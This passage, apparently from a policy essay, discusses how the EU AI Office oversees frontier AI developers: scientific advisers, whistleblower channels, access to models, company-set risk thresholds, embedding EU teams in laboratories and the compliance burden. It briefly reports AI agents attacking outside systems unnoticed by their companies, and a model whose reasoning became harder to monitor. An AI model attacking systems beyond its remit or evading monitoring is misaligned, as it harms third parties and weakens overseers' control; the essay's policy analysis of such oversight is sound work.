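The AI Office has some outside help. Its scientific panel, made up mostly of academics, held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about losses of control and whether humans can still monitor what models do, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel's members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's safety chapter. They know better than most people what a good Model Report should contain, but they may be less inclined to criticise the chapter. The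 AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and has invited bids for technical work, including safety tests of AI agents.

Insiders can use the whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel. Both could reveal information that a company left out of its report, such as a test it ran. Members of the public also have a complaint tool, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes it as a tool for AI systems. An independent researcher who finds a model's agents on someone else's website may therefore have no obvious way to report them.

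The Commission's biggest weakness used to be access to models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that in the spring of 2026 the Commission relied on companies to grant access voluntarily. The UK's AI Security Institute still relies on this, and Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it might not get to test the two companies' new models. Since 2 August, the Commission has had a legal right to access, which the institute lacks. But the institute has far more published experience of testing frontier models, and there is no public record of any evaluation under Article 92.

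The AI Office is probably best at finding contradictions, either between two of a company's own documents or between companies that describe the same risk differently. It can also test a few claims that look doubtful, but it could not repeat every important test on every new model. It is weakest when the company does not know what happened, because then an honest answer will still be wrong.

### Do companies set their own exam?

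Martino Lena, who proposed a public list of developers' value judgements, argues that access alone will not solve the problem. In her view, the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over, because companies partly decide for themselves what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. One of her examples is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released despite disclosing that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI relied on the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. More evaluators would not settle whether that was acceptable, because they would be applying OpenAI's standard.

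This is a fair description of the Code, under which each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. But the AI Office can challenge those criteria. It can ask, for example, why one company's threshold is twice as high as another's, and under Article 92 it can run tests of its own design. Virkkunen also told reporters that the Commission had sent guidance on external evaluations with its August requests, because models are now so advanced that judging them takes expertise and enough time. If the AI Office published that guidance, outsiders could also judge whether companies were following it.

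No company will stand out in a comparison if they all accept a similar level of risk. The AI Office would then need its own view of how much risk is too much.

### EU teams inside the laboratories

Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. The strongest reason for doing so is that in the summer of 2026, companies' agents attacked outside systems and the companies realised it only later. An official with access to the monitoring system might notice such an attack while it was happening, whereas a written request arrives weeks later. Companies have already accepted part of the idea. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

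Current law partly allows this. For a particular evaluation, the Commission can ask for the same access as employees have, including to the infrastructure. But each request needs a purpose and a deadline, so these requests could not easily support a permanent presence. Mondaq notes that the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, such as a developer's own chatbot. Oddly, Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for this when it investigates the model behind the chatbot.

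A permanent team would probably need either the company's agreement or a new law, and even a new law would not let EU officials into an office in San Francisco without American consent. Staffing would also be difficult, because two people at each of 10 companies would take up half of the present safety unit. Officials who spent years inside one company might come to see its risks as the company does, so the AI Office would have to rotate them. Short visits before major releases and after serious incidents would be a more realistic start.

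### Is the burden already too heavy?

Many in the industry think the rules are too demanding. Industry groups have objected to the complexity of the draft Code and asked for a higher compute threshold, which would exempt some developers from these duties. Large developers also have to report to US states, and engineers who answer regulators' questions have less time to work on safety.

Cost is not a strong objection for large developers. The training run in the main example would cost roughly $23 million at the compute price Erben and colleagues estimated. Having five people work on the disclosures for a year at $200,000 each would add $1 million. A careful company would do much of that work anyway, such as testing the model and securing its weights. Companies that cooperate early may also face fewer formal demands, as those that avoided the August requests did.

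The argument is stronger for small companies, which can write shorter Model Reports but face a maximum fine of €15 million however little they earn. It is also stronger when it concerns uncertainty rather than the volume of reporting. Providers still do not know exactly how serious an incident must be before they have to report it, how the AI Office decides whether a signatory is acting in good faith, or whether the Act covers a model that only their own staff use. The Commission could reduce that burden by answering these questions, without giving up any information it needs.

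*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement. Virkkunen wants the rules enforced because competition has become so intense that companies may release products they have not tested enough. Some industry leaders share part of that concern. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in Dublin that incidents so far had been small because the systems were not yet very powerful, and that bigger incidents could follow within a year or a few years unless companies put in more work.
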